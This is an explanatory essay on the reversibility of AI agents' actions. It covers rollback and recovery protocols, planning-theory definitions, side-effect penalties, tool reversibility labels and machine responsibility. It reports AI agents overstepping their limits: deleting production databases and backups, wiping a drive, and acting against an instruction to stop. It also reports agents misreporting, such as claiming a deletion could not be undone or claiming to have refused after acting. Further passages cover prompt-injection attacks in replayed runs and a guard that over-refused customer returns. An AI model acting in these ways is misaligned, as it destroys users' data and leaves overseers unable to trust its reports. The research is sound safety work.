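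*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by having a language model review the agent's progress at intervals, even if the agent hasn't asked for help. The method also controls what the agent may remember after a rollback. A note that a supplier rejects orders below one tonne is still true, but a note that a price list was saved may now be false, because the rollback may have removed the file. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks.

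### How common is rollback?

Few researchers have worked on this. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, on the memory and other state that agents keep between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27, about 6 per cent, exposed any mechanism for rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the state had become corrupted, or what resources it took. The team searched specifically for work on rollback, so gaps in the search probably don't explain the low count, though they describe their figures as estimates, not a census.

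The count of 27 combines three kinds of rollback, so even fewer systems can reverse what an agent did to the outside world. Internal-state rollback restores the agent's memory. *ChronoMem* (2026), for example, keeps versions of an agent's memory so that a user can return to an earlier one, which might help if an attacker had planted false information there. Workflow rollback returns a task to an earlier step. External-effect rollback reverses or compensates for changes outside the agent and its task, as when an agent cancels a hotel booking. Only external-effect rollback could have helped with the furniture maker's order for oak.

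## What cannot be undone, and why?

The furniture maker can roll back its own computers, but it could return the oak only because the supplier agreed. It cannot change what Martin remembers. Engineers who studied crash recovery ran into the same limit decades ago. They couldn't remove it, so they worked out when it is safe to let anything leave the system.

### Why output has to wait

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses "the outside world" to mean everything a system deals with that cannot roll back. For example, a printer can't take back a character it has printed, and Gray's cash machine can't take back banknotes it has dispensed.

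Suppose the company's sales agent calculates a delivery charge from the current fuel price and emails a customer a quote of £412. The computer crashes before saving any of this. The agent restarts from an earlier checkpoint, looks up the fuel price again, which has risen, and calculates a quote of £431. The company now has no record of the quote the customer received.

The output commit problem is that before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. An agent that emails a customer a quote therefore has to save the quote, or everything it needs to reproduce it, before sending the email. It also has to save the customer's reply before acting on it, because the customer may not send it twice.

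Some recent agents hold back output for a related reason. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes an agent that starts looking things up before the user has finished giving instructions, but delays any tool call that would change something until it receives a final confirmation.

Saving first protects against crashes but doesn't prevent bad decisions. Even if the mail server had followed the rule perfectly when the agent emailed the hotel's drawing to Martin, the drawing would still have leaked, and the company would only have had a reliable record of it.

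### The domino effect

Rollback is difficult even inside a company when programs exchange messages. If a program rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back too. Otherwise the receiver's records would show a message that no program sent. Elnozahy and colleagues call this rollback propagation.

Suppose the furniture maker runs separate agents for sales, stock and purchasing, all started at 9:00. The sales agent saves a checkpoint at 9:10, the stock agent at 9:20 and the purchasing agent at 9:30. The purchasing agent crashes at 9:40.

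| Agent that goes back | To its state at | Message this cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 9:30 | To stock, 9:35 |
| Stock | 9:20 | To sales, 9:25 |
| Sales | 9:10 | To purchasing, 9:15 |
| Purchasing, again | 9:00 | To stock, 9:05 |
| Stock, again | 9:00 | To sales, 9:07 |
| Sales, again | 9:00 | None |

One crash has erased the whole morning's work for all three agents, despite their checkpoints. This is called the domino effect. If the sales agent had promised a customer a delivery date at 9:26, it would also have lost its record of the promise, but the customer would still remember it.

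The agents can prevent the domino effect by saving their checkpoints together. In the simplest version, a coordinator tells every agent to stop, let messages in transit arrive, save its state and report back. No agent carries on until all of them have reported. Recovery is then easy, but an email to a customer may have to wait until all three agents have saved. Elnozahy and colleagues rate this method "very slow" at releasing output.

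Alternatively, each agent can write every incoming message to durable storage before acting on it. After a crash, the agent replays the messages to return to the state it was in, so the other agents don't have to roll back. This method releases output fastest, but it briefly delays every message. It works only if the log captures everything that could differ on replay, which for an AI agent includes the language model's replies.

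### Mistakes that surface late

If a program has already gone wrong, saving its state before every output preserves the fault. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) measured how often this happens. They planted programming errors, such as deleted lines of code, in a text editor and a database program, and collected about 50 crashes for each of seven kinds of error. In 37 per cent of the editor's crashes and 33 per cent of the database's, the program had saved its state after the error took effect. Those were exactly the runs that failed to recover, even though the researchers had switched off the error for the second attempt.

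Lowell and colleagues also estimated that automatic recovery would fail in about 90 per cent of crashes caused by faults in the application itself. Most of these failures would come from bugs that recur every time the program runs the same way, so returning to a saved state leads to the same crash. The estimate is rough because the share of such bugs is taken from studies of other programs. They advise programmers to make faulty programs crash sooner, for example by checking the data for errors just before each save.

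An agent's plausible mistake can be harder to notice than a crash because the agent keeps running. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 reported incidents. In one, Lovable, an AI tool for building websites, wrote an access check backwards, letting in people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one application exposed 18,697 user records. Correcting the code stops further leaks, but anyone who copied the records still has them.

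### Leaks, deaths and deleted backups

How much a leak matters depends partly on whether the owner can make the leaked information useless. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Some of that content was passwords and access keys, which an owner can replace, but an owner can't replace a trade secret in the code.

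Death is the clearest example of an irreversible effect. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when the car, steering itself on Autopilot, drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway. A court can order a payment to the driver's family, but no payment can compensate the driver. Smaller physical effects can be just as permanent. When an Australian telecoms company's software kept sending out technicians by mistake, staff struggled to stop it, and stopping it could not recover the hours and fuel already used.

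In other cases an action is irreversible only because it destroyed the means of undoing it. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database of the company PocketOS, along with every backup on the same storage volume. The agent had used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed deletion. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's temporary files, erased a user's entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Backups that the agents had no permission to delete would have made both mistakes recoverable, but a backup cannot reverse a leak or a death.

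In 42 of the 695 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. The incidents come from public databases that rely largely on press reports, and the press rarely covers a deletion that someone fixes in ten minutes, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens with agents in general.

### When someone has used the result

An agent's own later steps can rely on a faulty result, just as other people can. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that checks three people's calendars, proposes some times and sends invitations for one of them, but later discovers that its copy of one calendar was outdated. The software can easily roll back the calendar check and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, and their time may not be on the new list of proposed times.

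DART is software that checks for this kind of dependence before allowing a rollback. If a later step has already used the faulty result, DART reruns the whole task instead of rolling back that one step. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DART recovered correctly in every case of this kind, while restoring only the faulty step failed. But people have to specify in advance what each step passes on to the next, and DART can detect only the dependence they specified. If one of the three people has bought a train ticket because of the invitation, DART can't detect the purchase, and rerunning the task won't refund the ticket.

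### Paying twice

Rollback can cause new irreversible effects. Suppose an agent pays Bob $500, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. It does not remember paying, so it pays again. Banks guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same one. This safeguard works only if the program repeats its request exactly, which a language model may not do. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with a simulated bank. After a restore, the agent made up a new reference, and the bank treated the request as a new payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

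The software that runs the agent can cause the same problem on its own. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five widely used agent frameworks, with simple scripted tasks in place of a language model. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run continues "without re-running completed work", but Khan found that it repeated completed steps, including their outside effects. LangGraph did not repeat finished work when a run paused to wait for a person, but did so after a sudden crash. LlamaIndex Workflows openly repeats some steps, and developers are told to make them safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment program from one framework to another could therefore start paying some bills twice without changing the program's logic.

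Khan also found that when several processes resumed the same LangGraph run at the same moment after it had paused at an approval gate, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. One person's approval could therefore authorise several payments. Khan fixed this with a shared record that lets only the first process use the approval.

Preventing repeated payments requires a similar record, stored where a rollback can't erase it. When the restored agent asks to pay Bob, the software finds the earlier payment and returns its result without contacting the bank. Zheng and colleagues suggest using a second language model to recognise the repeat from details such as the amount and the recipient, but they hadn't yet built this. That model could mistake a genuine second payment of $500 for a repeat, or let a repeat through. Ding and colleagues warn that a restored agent may also regain a permission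 that someone has since revoked.

### Undo in practice

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi tested several common ways of undoing a computer's action, as part of a project to classify agents' tools by reversibility. In the first experiment, an agent's tool edited a text file, and in some runs another writer changed the file before the undo. They compared three methods. The first restored the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since that edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and at the time of the undo, and tries to remove only what the agent changed.

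| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Each cell covers four versions of the test file, which all gave the same result. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. In four of those cases, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later work. In the other four, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

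The second experiment used Git, a program that developers use to record successive versions of their files, called commits. Git's documented command for undoing the latest commit worked in ordinary cases. But if the agent had made its commit in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to detect that a merge is under way. This happened with both test files. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

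Waghmare and Sufi ran similar tests on SQLite, a small database program. After the agent created a table, deleting the table usually restored the database. But if someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. An undo that first checked for later changes did not delete the table, so the row was kept.

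In the last experiment, restoring a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text typed in an editor that allows formatting. If the page saved every keystroke on the computer, the draft came back in all three. An agent that closes a tab may therefore do no harm or destroy an hour's writing, depending on how someone else built the page.

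These small tests target particular claims about undo, so they don't estimate how often undo fails in ordinary use. The four versions of the text file differ only in their characters and line endings, so eight failures out of eight is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The browser tests used different settings and methods of control, so Safari itself may not explain the difference. The tests also didn't cover files being edited at the moment of the undo or outsiders reading anything. The Git results are more useful, because one counterexample is enough to show that a documented undo command doesn't always work.

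### Back to the start, or as if it had never happened

"Undone" can mean that the earlier state is restored, or that everyone is as well off as if the action had never happened. In the lost-row example, the database was restored exactly to its earlier state, but the person who had added the row was worse off.

An action can also fail the first standard and meet the second. Suppose the customer whom Andrew's agent removed from the gym's waiting list had been third in line, and three places came free before anyone noticed. The gym could restore the list by putting the customer back in third position, but the class would be full and the customer would miss it. If the gym instead made room for the customer in the class, the list would stay altered but the customer would have lost nothing.

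Software can check the first standard by comparing the state after the undo with a saved copy. The second requires a comparison with the class as it would have been if the agent had left the list alone, and no saved copy of that can exist. If only two places had come free, the customer would have missed the class anyway.

Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking that an undo removes the mistake and preserves legitimate changes made since. That check would catch the lost row but not the missed class, because the customer lost a turn but changed nothing after the agent acted.

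## Can a system tell in advance whether an action can be undone?

If a system may act alone only when an action is reversible, it needs to know before acting whether the action can be undone. The simplest way to find out is to ask the agent.

An incident in July 2025 shows why that is risky. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin's posts on X, the agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

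The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the deleted data couldn't be recovered, and he could have lost it if he had believed this. Before a deletion, such pessimism is useful because it gives the agent a reason to ask first. But an agent that doesn't know how its platform stores backups could just as easily say that a backup exists when it doesn't.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested the related skill of recognising when not to act. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, and 13 scored below 50 per cent. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Newer models may score better, but such false claims are a good reason to put the check outside the model.

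### A route back from every state

Researchers in automated planning write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They describe the world with variables, such as a truck's location, and a state gives every variable a value. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which change some of the values.

In this setting, reversibility has an exact definition. An action *a* is reversible over a set of states if, from each state *s* in the set where it applies, some later sequence of actions π leads back to *s*:

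π(a(s)) = s

Here a(s) is the state just after the action, and π(a(s)) is the state after the action and then the sequence. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives the example of a truck on one-way roads. The truck drives from A to B and can't turn round, but the drive is reversible if roads run from B to C and from C to A. If no route leads back to A, the drive is irreversible.

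The sequence that undoes an action may differ from state to state. Suppose the furniture maker's agent marks an order "approved", whatever its status was before. Someone can undo this by setting the order back to "draft" if it was a draft, or to "on hold" if it was on hold. But they have to remember the earlier status, because the approved order looks the same in both cases.

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stricter notion, uniform reversibility, which requires the same sequence of actions to undo an action whichever state in the set it was taken in. Marking an order "approved" fails this test because the right way to undo it depends on the order's previous status. It would pass if the tool accepted only drafts, because setting the order back to "draft" would then always undo it. A tool designer can therefore sometimes make an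 action easier to undo by restricting when it can be used.

The definition can also take circumstances into account. If the truck can enter C only when no other truck is there, the route back through C works only from some states. The drive is then uniformly reversible over the states in which C is free, and a system could check whether C is free before setting off.

The definition requires an exact return, but only for the variables in the model. Suppose a model of email has a variable for whether a message is in Martin's inbox and an action that recalls the message, but no variable for what Martin has read. A planner could then validly prove that sending the hotel's drawing was reversible, even though recalling it would not undo the leak.

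### How hard is the check?

Looking for a way to undo an action is a planning problem whose goal is the state before the action. The search is hard because there are so many possible states. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion combinations, and an office database has far more than thirty.

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how much the time or memory needed to solve it grows with its size in the worst case. In the usual setting, where every action has one certain result, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, though the time required may be enormous.

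Deciding whether an action is reversible is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution, because adding two actions turns any planning problem into a question about reversibility. "Start" leads from a new, artificial state to the problem's starting state, and "finish" leads from any goal state back to the artificial one. "Start" is then reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution.

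| Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a way back, if every action has one certain result? | PSPACE-complete |
| Might there be a way back, if results are uncertain? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is a way back guaranteed, if results are uncertain? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can every instance of a general action be reversed, with a fixed set of objects? | ExpSpace-complete |
| The same, with any objects and any logical description of the states? | Undecidable |

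The results for actions with uncertain outcomes come from *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025). An EXPTIME-complete problem can take exponential time to solve, and no method can be fast on every case.

*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) extends the theory to action schemas, which are general actions such as "load a package into a truck". With a fixed set of objects, a program can list every combination of package, truck and place and check each one, but the list can be exponentially long. This makes the problem ExpSpace-complete, meaning the memory it needs can grow exponentially.

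No program can decide reversibility in the most general form of the problem, where the number of objects is unlimited and any sentence of first-order logic can describe the set of states. This is because no program can decide, for every such sentence, whether some finite world fits it, and if none does, every action is trivially reversible over the empty set. Morak and colleagues attribute the undecidability solely to allowing any first-order sentence to describe the states, and the designer of a shopping agent is unlikely to need that freedom.

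These results rule out a checker that is both fast and complete for every possible description, but a particular action may still be easy to check. Chrpa and colleagues proved that if one sequence undoes an action from every state, it can involve only variables that appear in the action's precondition. So a program checking whether one sequence can always bring the truck back can ignore the packages. If the precondition has four yes-or-no variables, there are 16 combinations to search, however large the warehouse is. If no route back exists even when all other variables are ignored, the action is irreversible everywhere.

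In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) applied similar shortcuts to 1,871 actions from standard planning tests. None of their searches ran out of time. They found at least a possible way back for 900 actions and proved 158 irreversible, but 813 remained undecided. The difficulty therefore leads mainly to undecided cases, which a cautious system can treat as irreversible and refer to a person. This is less convenient but no less safe. However, no algorithm can make up for an effect that the model leaves out.

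### What does the way back cost?

An action may be reversible but too costly to undo. Canonaco and colleagues at JPMorgan illustrate this with a shopping agent that can search for a product, add it to the cart, remove it, and order it. The agent can cancel the order before it ships or return the item afterward. Returning an item costs 10 units, and every other step costs 1. If the item sells out before the agent adds it to the cart, the agent has to search again.

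| Action | What happens | Cheapest way back | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | Item goes in the cart | Remove | 1 | 1 |
| Add to cart | Item sells out | Search | 1 | 1 |
| Place order | Not yet shipped | Cancel, search, add | 3 | No limit |
| Place order | Already shipped | Return, search, add | 12 | No limit |

Undoing an order means getting back to a full cart. After returning the item, the agent has to find it again and add it to the cart, but the item may sell out again as the agent tries to add it. Each failure adds another search and another attempt, so undoing the order could take 12, 14, 16 or any higher even number of actions.

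Canonaco and colleagues therefore define two budgets. The weak budget is the lowest possible cost of a successful recovery after the worst result the action can have. It is 12 for the order. The strong budget is the most that recovery can cost when the agent follows a plan guaranteed to succeed whatever happens. It is 1 for adding to the cart and has no limit for the order.

Their rule is to let the agent act alone only if the strong budget is finite and acceptably small. Otherwise, the agent should ask a person first. A small weak budget isn't enough, because it means only that recovery could stay within that budget with luck. An agent with a limit of 5 could fill the cart but would have to ask before ordering. A program can sometimes reject an action without a full search. For example, undoing a shipped order always includes a return that costs 10, so the order can't meet a limit of 5.

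The strong budget can be too strict. If each attempt to add the item succeeds with probability *p*, undoing a shipped order costs 10 + 2/*p* on average, which is only 14 even when half the attempts fail. Canonaco and colleagues don't use averages because their models contain no probabilities.

The order also looks harder to undo than it is because the agent must restore the full cart. Most customers who regret a purchase want their money back and don't care what is in the cart. If the target were only to have no order, undoing it would cost 1 before shipping and 10 at any time afterwards. A company that adopts this rule has to decide what undoing an action must restore before it can set a budget.

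In the tests on 1,871 actions, with budgets counted in steps, only 383 actions had a finite strong budget, and none of these budgets exceeded 2 steps. For another 506 actions, the guarantee held only if repeated attempts eventually succeeded, but 504 of those came from a single planning domain, so the proportion would probably be different elsewhere. The searches also used a restricted set of actions, and a wider search might find ways back that take fewer steps.

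### Learning from experience

Planners need a model of the world. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, tried to do without a complete model. In an early approach, the agent also learns a reset policy, which returns it to where it started, and avoids any action after which this policy would probably fail.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) identifies two problems with penalizing an agent when it can no longer return to its starting state. First, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible events that it didn't cause. In a sushi restaurant, for example, it has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer at the end can eat it. Second, once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the starting state, so breaking a hundred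 more adds nothing to the penalty.

Their solution, relative reachability, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

penalty = β × (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states *s*, and R measures how easily the agent can reach *s*, from 0 for never to 1 for already there. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its last step, and β sets how much side effects matter compared with the task. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for each state that its action has made harder to reach. For the gym's waiting list, no saved copy could show what would have happened without the agent, but here a simulator can.

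Suppose a room has two vases, each whole or broken, so there are four states. If distance doesn't matter and β is 1, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both raises the penalty to 0.75. Each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. In a room with ten vases, breaking the last one adds less than 0.001, because the formula counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback.

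In one of the tiny grid worlds used to test the penalty, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. A penalty based only on whether the earlier state was still reachable didn't prevent this, because any move of the box received the maximum penalty. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

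The exact formula compares every state with every other, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world. "Doing nothing" can also be a bad baseline. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling it.

Later methods estimated reversibility directly from experience. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues trained a program to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, such as a glass being whole and then broken, the step between them is probably irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a learned classifier to check whether an agent's current state looked irreversible.

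*Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a score for each action in each state. After the action, the program waits up to *K* steps. If the agent returns to the earlier state in that time, *y* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The program then updates the score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × y

With a small α, the score gradually approaches the probability of a return within *K* steps. Because it measures whether the agent does return rather than whether it could, an agent that never cancels an order would learn that orders are irreversible, even if the shop has a "cancel" button.

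Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, used a measure of distance that depends on direction. The program turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance from *x* to *y* is the sum of the increases from *x* to *y*, ignoring any decreases. If an upright cup is (2, 5) and a tipped cup is (2, 1), the distance from upright to tipped is 0 and the distance back is 4. A large return distance is a sign that the change may be irreversible.

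Hu tested this on four simulated tasks with small images, including a cup that can tip over and a box that can get stuck. The return distance ranked a randomly chosen irreversible change above a randomly chosen other change 95 to 100 per cent of the time. An existing method did so 39 to 59 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50.

Hu's program learned each task from 50,000 random moves, which included tipping the cup over. That is acceptable in a simulator, but no company will let an agent learn which deletions are permanent by deleting databases at random. Instead, people have mostly written down which actions in office software can be undone.

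### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi, whose experiments on files and browser tabs showed how often the ability to undo an action depends on circumstances, also proposed a set of labels for agents' tools. They applied the labels to 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
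|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act alone | 333 |
| R1 | The principal restores the earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action compensates at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

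Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57 per cent) are in R4. The share of agents' changes that are permanent may be different, because an agent might use one R1 tool a thousand times a day and never use most of the others.

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or used the changed state. An unknown tool goes into R4 unless trusted information from its maker supports a lower class. The class can also depend on what the agent asks the tool to do, which is hard to judge from the wording of the request. A database request that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, may still call a function that changes data.

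Waghmare and Sufi compared their labels with the tools' own annotations, in which developers can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Of the 481 tools with comparable annotations, 118 were in a different class under the annotations than under the labels. For 20 tools, the annotations would have let the agent skip an approval that the labels required, and for 41 they would have required an unnecessary one. Ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi consider irreversible were annotated as read-only. Part of the disagreement was unavoidable because the annotations cannot express compensation.

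But the labels are drafts written with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI, so the review was not independent. The sample also deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which may be harder to classify than the rest. The 51 per cent match is therefore a poor estimate of the labels' accuracy. Some ratings differed because of different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery. A label that doesn't state those assumptions is of little use to a company whose circumstances differ.

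Zhai and colleagues, who sorted actions into four classes, treat a task's "reversibility ratio" as determined by its tools and known before the task starts. That works for a simulated hotel with a fixed cancellation rule, but not for closing a browser tab, whose effect depends on the page.

To see how the labels would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how often different rules would have made the agent stop and ask for approval. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could connect 29 of the successful attacks to a particular action.

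| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Distinguish only reading from writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Use the labels and track what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The improvement from 18 to 29 attacks stopped came entirely from how the last rule treats web pages. A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, so once the agent has read any data, the rule moves opening a page from R0 to R4 unless the site is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated opening a page as ordinary reading, the rule stopped only 18 attacks.

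The labels did not reduce the number of interruptions. Of 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a request for approval, compared with 118 when actions were simply divided into reading and writing. Saving a copy before the agent added text to a private file would have removed one of the 1,904 requests. Since this was a replay, it can't show whether anyone would have refused the dangerous requests, or what the agent would have done next.

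### Refusing actions without an inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a specific way to undo each change an agent proposes. People first write down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it or compensates for it, and how confident they are. Before the agent acts, POLAR uses these entries and the current records to build a sequence of steps meant to undo the change. It doesn't run the sequence, so the proposed recovery is untested.

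Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores the writer's confidence *w*. A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, a compensation scores 0.72, so the agent may not proceed.

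Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six fairly small models. POLAR improved the average result in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the shop, most models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

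Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed the entries that POLAR needs to find a way to undo a change, so it refused nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. An agent that makes many mistakes may do better simply because something stops it from acting. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm either version prevented.

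A more basic problem is that an agent that refuses every action without an inverse can end up refusing the action that made an earlier one reversible. In the shop, with gpt-oss-120B, POLAR blocked returns of delivered goods more often than any other action, refusing them 150 times. It scored returns as irreversible because they have effects outside the shop's system, but a return is also how a customer undoes a purchase, and customers may well have asked for the returns that POLAR blocked.

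## Can a machine be responsible for what it does?

Under the weaker form of the design rule, a system may take an irreversible step on its own as long as some party will answer for it. If the system itself could be that party, the furniture maker's agent could email drawings to anyone, and the hotel would have to take its complaint to the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether holding the agent responsible could ever make sense, largely because they disagree about what responsibility requires.

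### Moral agents that nobody blames

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) requires little of a moral agent. Such an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and able to cause good or evil, but it doesn't need free will, feelings or intentions. An interactive system changes state in response to its surroundings, an autonomous one can also change state without an outside stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which it does so as it gains experience. Suppose a human and a machine both care for patients in a hospital, and one cures a patient while the other kills one. An observer who saw only that both carers were interactive, autonomous and adaptable couldn't tell which was human, so Floridi and Sanders see no reason to call only one of them a moral agent.

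Whether a system meets the three criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features the observer considers. One of their examples is Menace, which Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move, removes those beads after a defeat, and adds more of the same colours after a draw or a win. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, but someone who watches a tournament sees Menace improve, so at that level it counts as adaptable. Someone who can see the beads finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing them, and at that level Menace isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent.

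The furniture maker's agent is similar if it keeps notes on past orders. The purchasing manager, who sees only its emails, would say it learns. An engineer who can read the notes might see an unchanging program applied to a growing file. Floridi and Sanders don't think this makes the answer arbitrary, because some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others.

The criteria are still broad. Corporations meet them, as Floridi and Sanders intend, and many AI agents built on language models would too. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that even an octopus's tentacles meet them.

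Floridi and Sanders can accept so many moral agents because they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and responsible only if it also had the right kind of intentions. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is accountable for the rescue but not responsible for it, because to the dog the search is a game. Accountability in this sense is much weaker than in the design rule, because the source of a harm need not explain itself to anyone. The agent that leaked the drawing was accountable in their sense as soon as it sent the email, but that did not help the hotel.

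Floridi and Sanders do propose sanctions for a system that exceeds a tolerance set by people, such as an email filter that misfiles too many messages. People could monitor and modify it, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup. They concede that these measures are no more a punishment than raising a river's banks after a flood, but they may prevent a repeat. If the agent chose the wrong Martin because it compared only first names, a developer could correct the fault for every company that uses the same software, whereas a reprimand usually improves one employee at most. Deleting only the furniture maker's copy would leave the fault in all the others. None of these sanctions would compensate the hotel, and deletion might destroy the records that would explain the leak.

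### If companies can be responsible, why not machines?

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), requires more than Floridi and Sanders do, and starts from non-human agents that people already hold responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap in responsibility.

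However, wanting to fill a gap doesn't show that anything can fill it. As List points out, a hurricane doesn't become responsible for its damage because no person is. List therefore sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency:** the entity can judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to it.
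- **Control:** it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A well-organised company can meet all three. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can argue with it. If the hotel writes that its drawings should never have been in a shared folder, the furniture maker can consider the complaint, accept it and move the drawings. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an entity "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't be conversable too, but he did not claim in 2021 that any existing system was.

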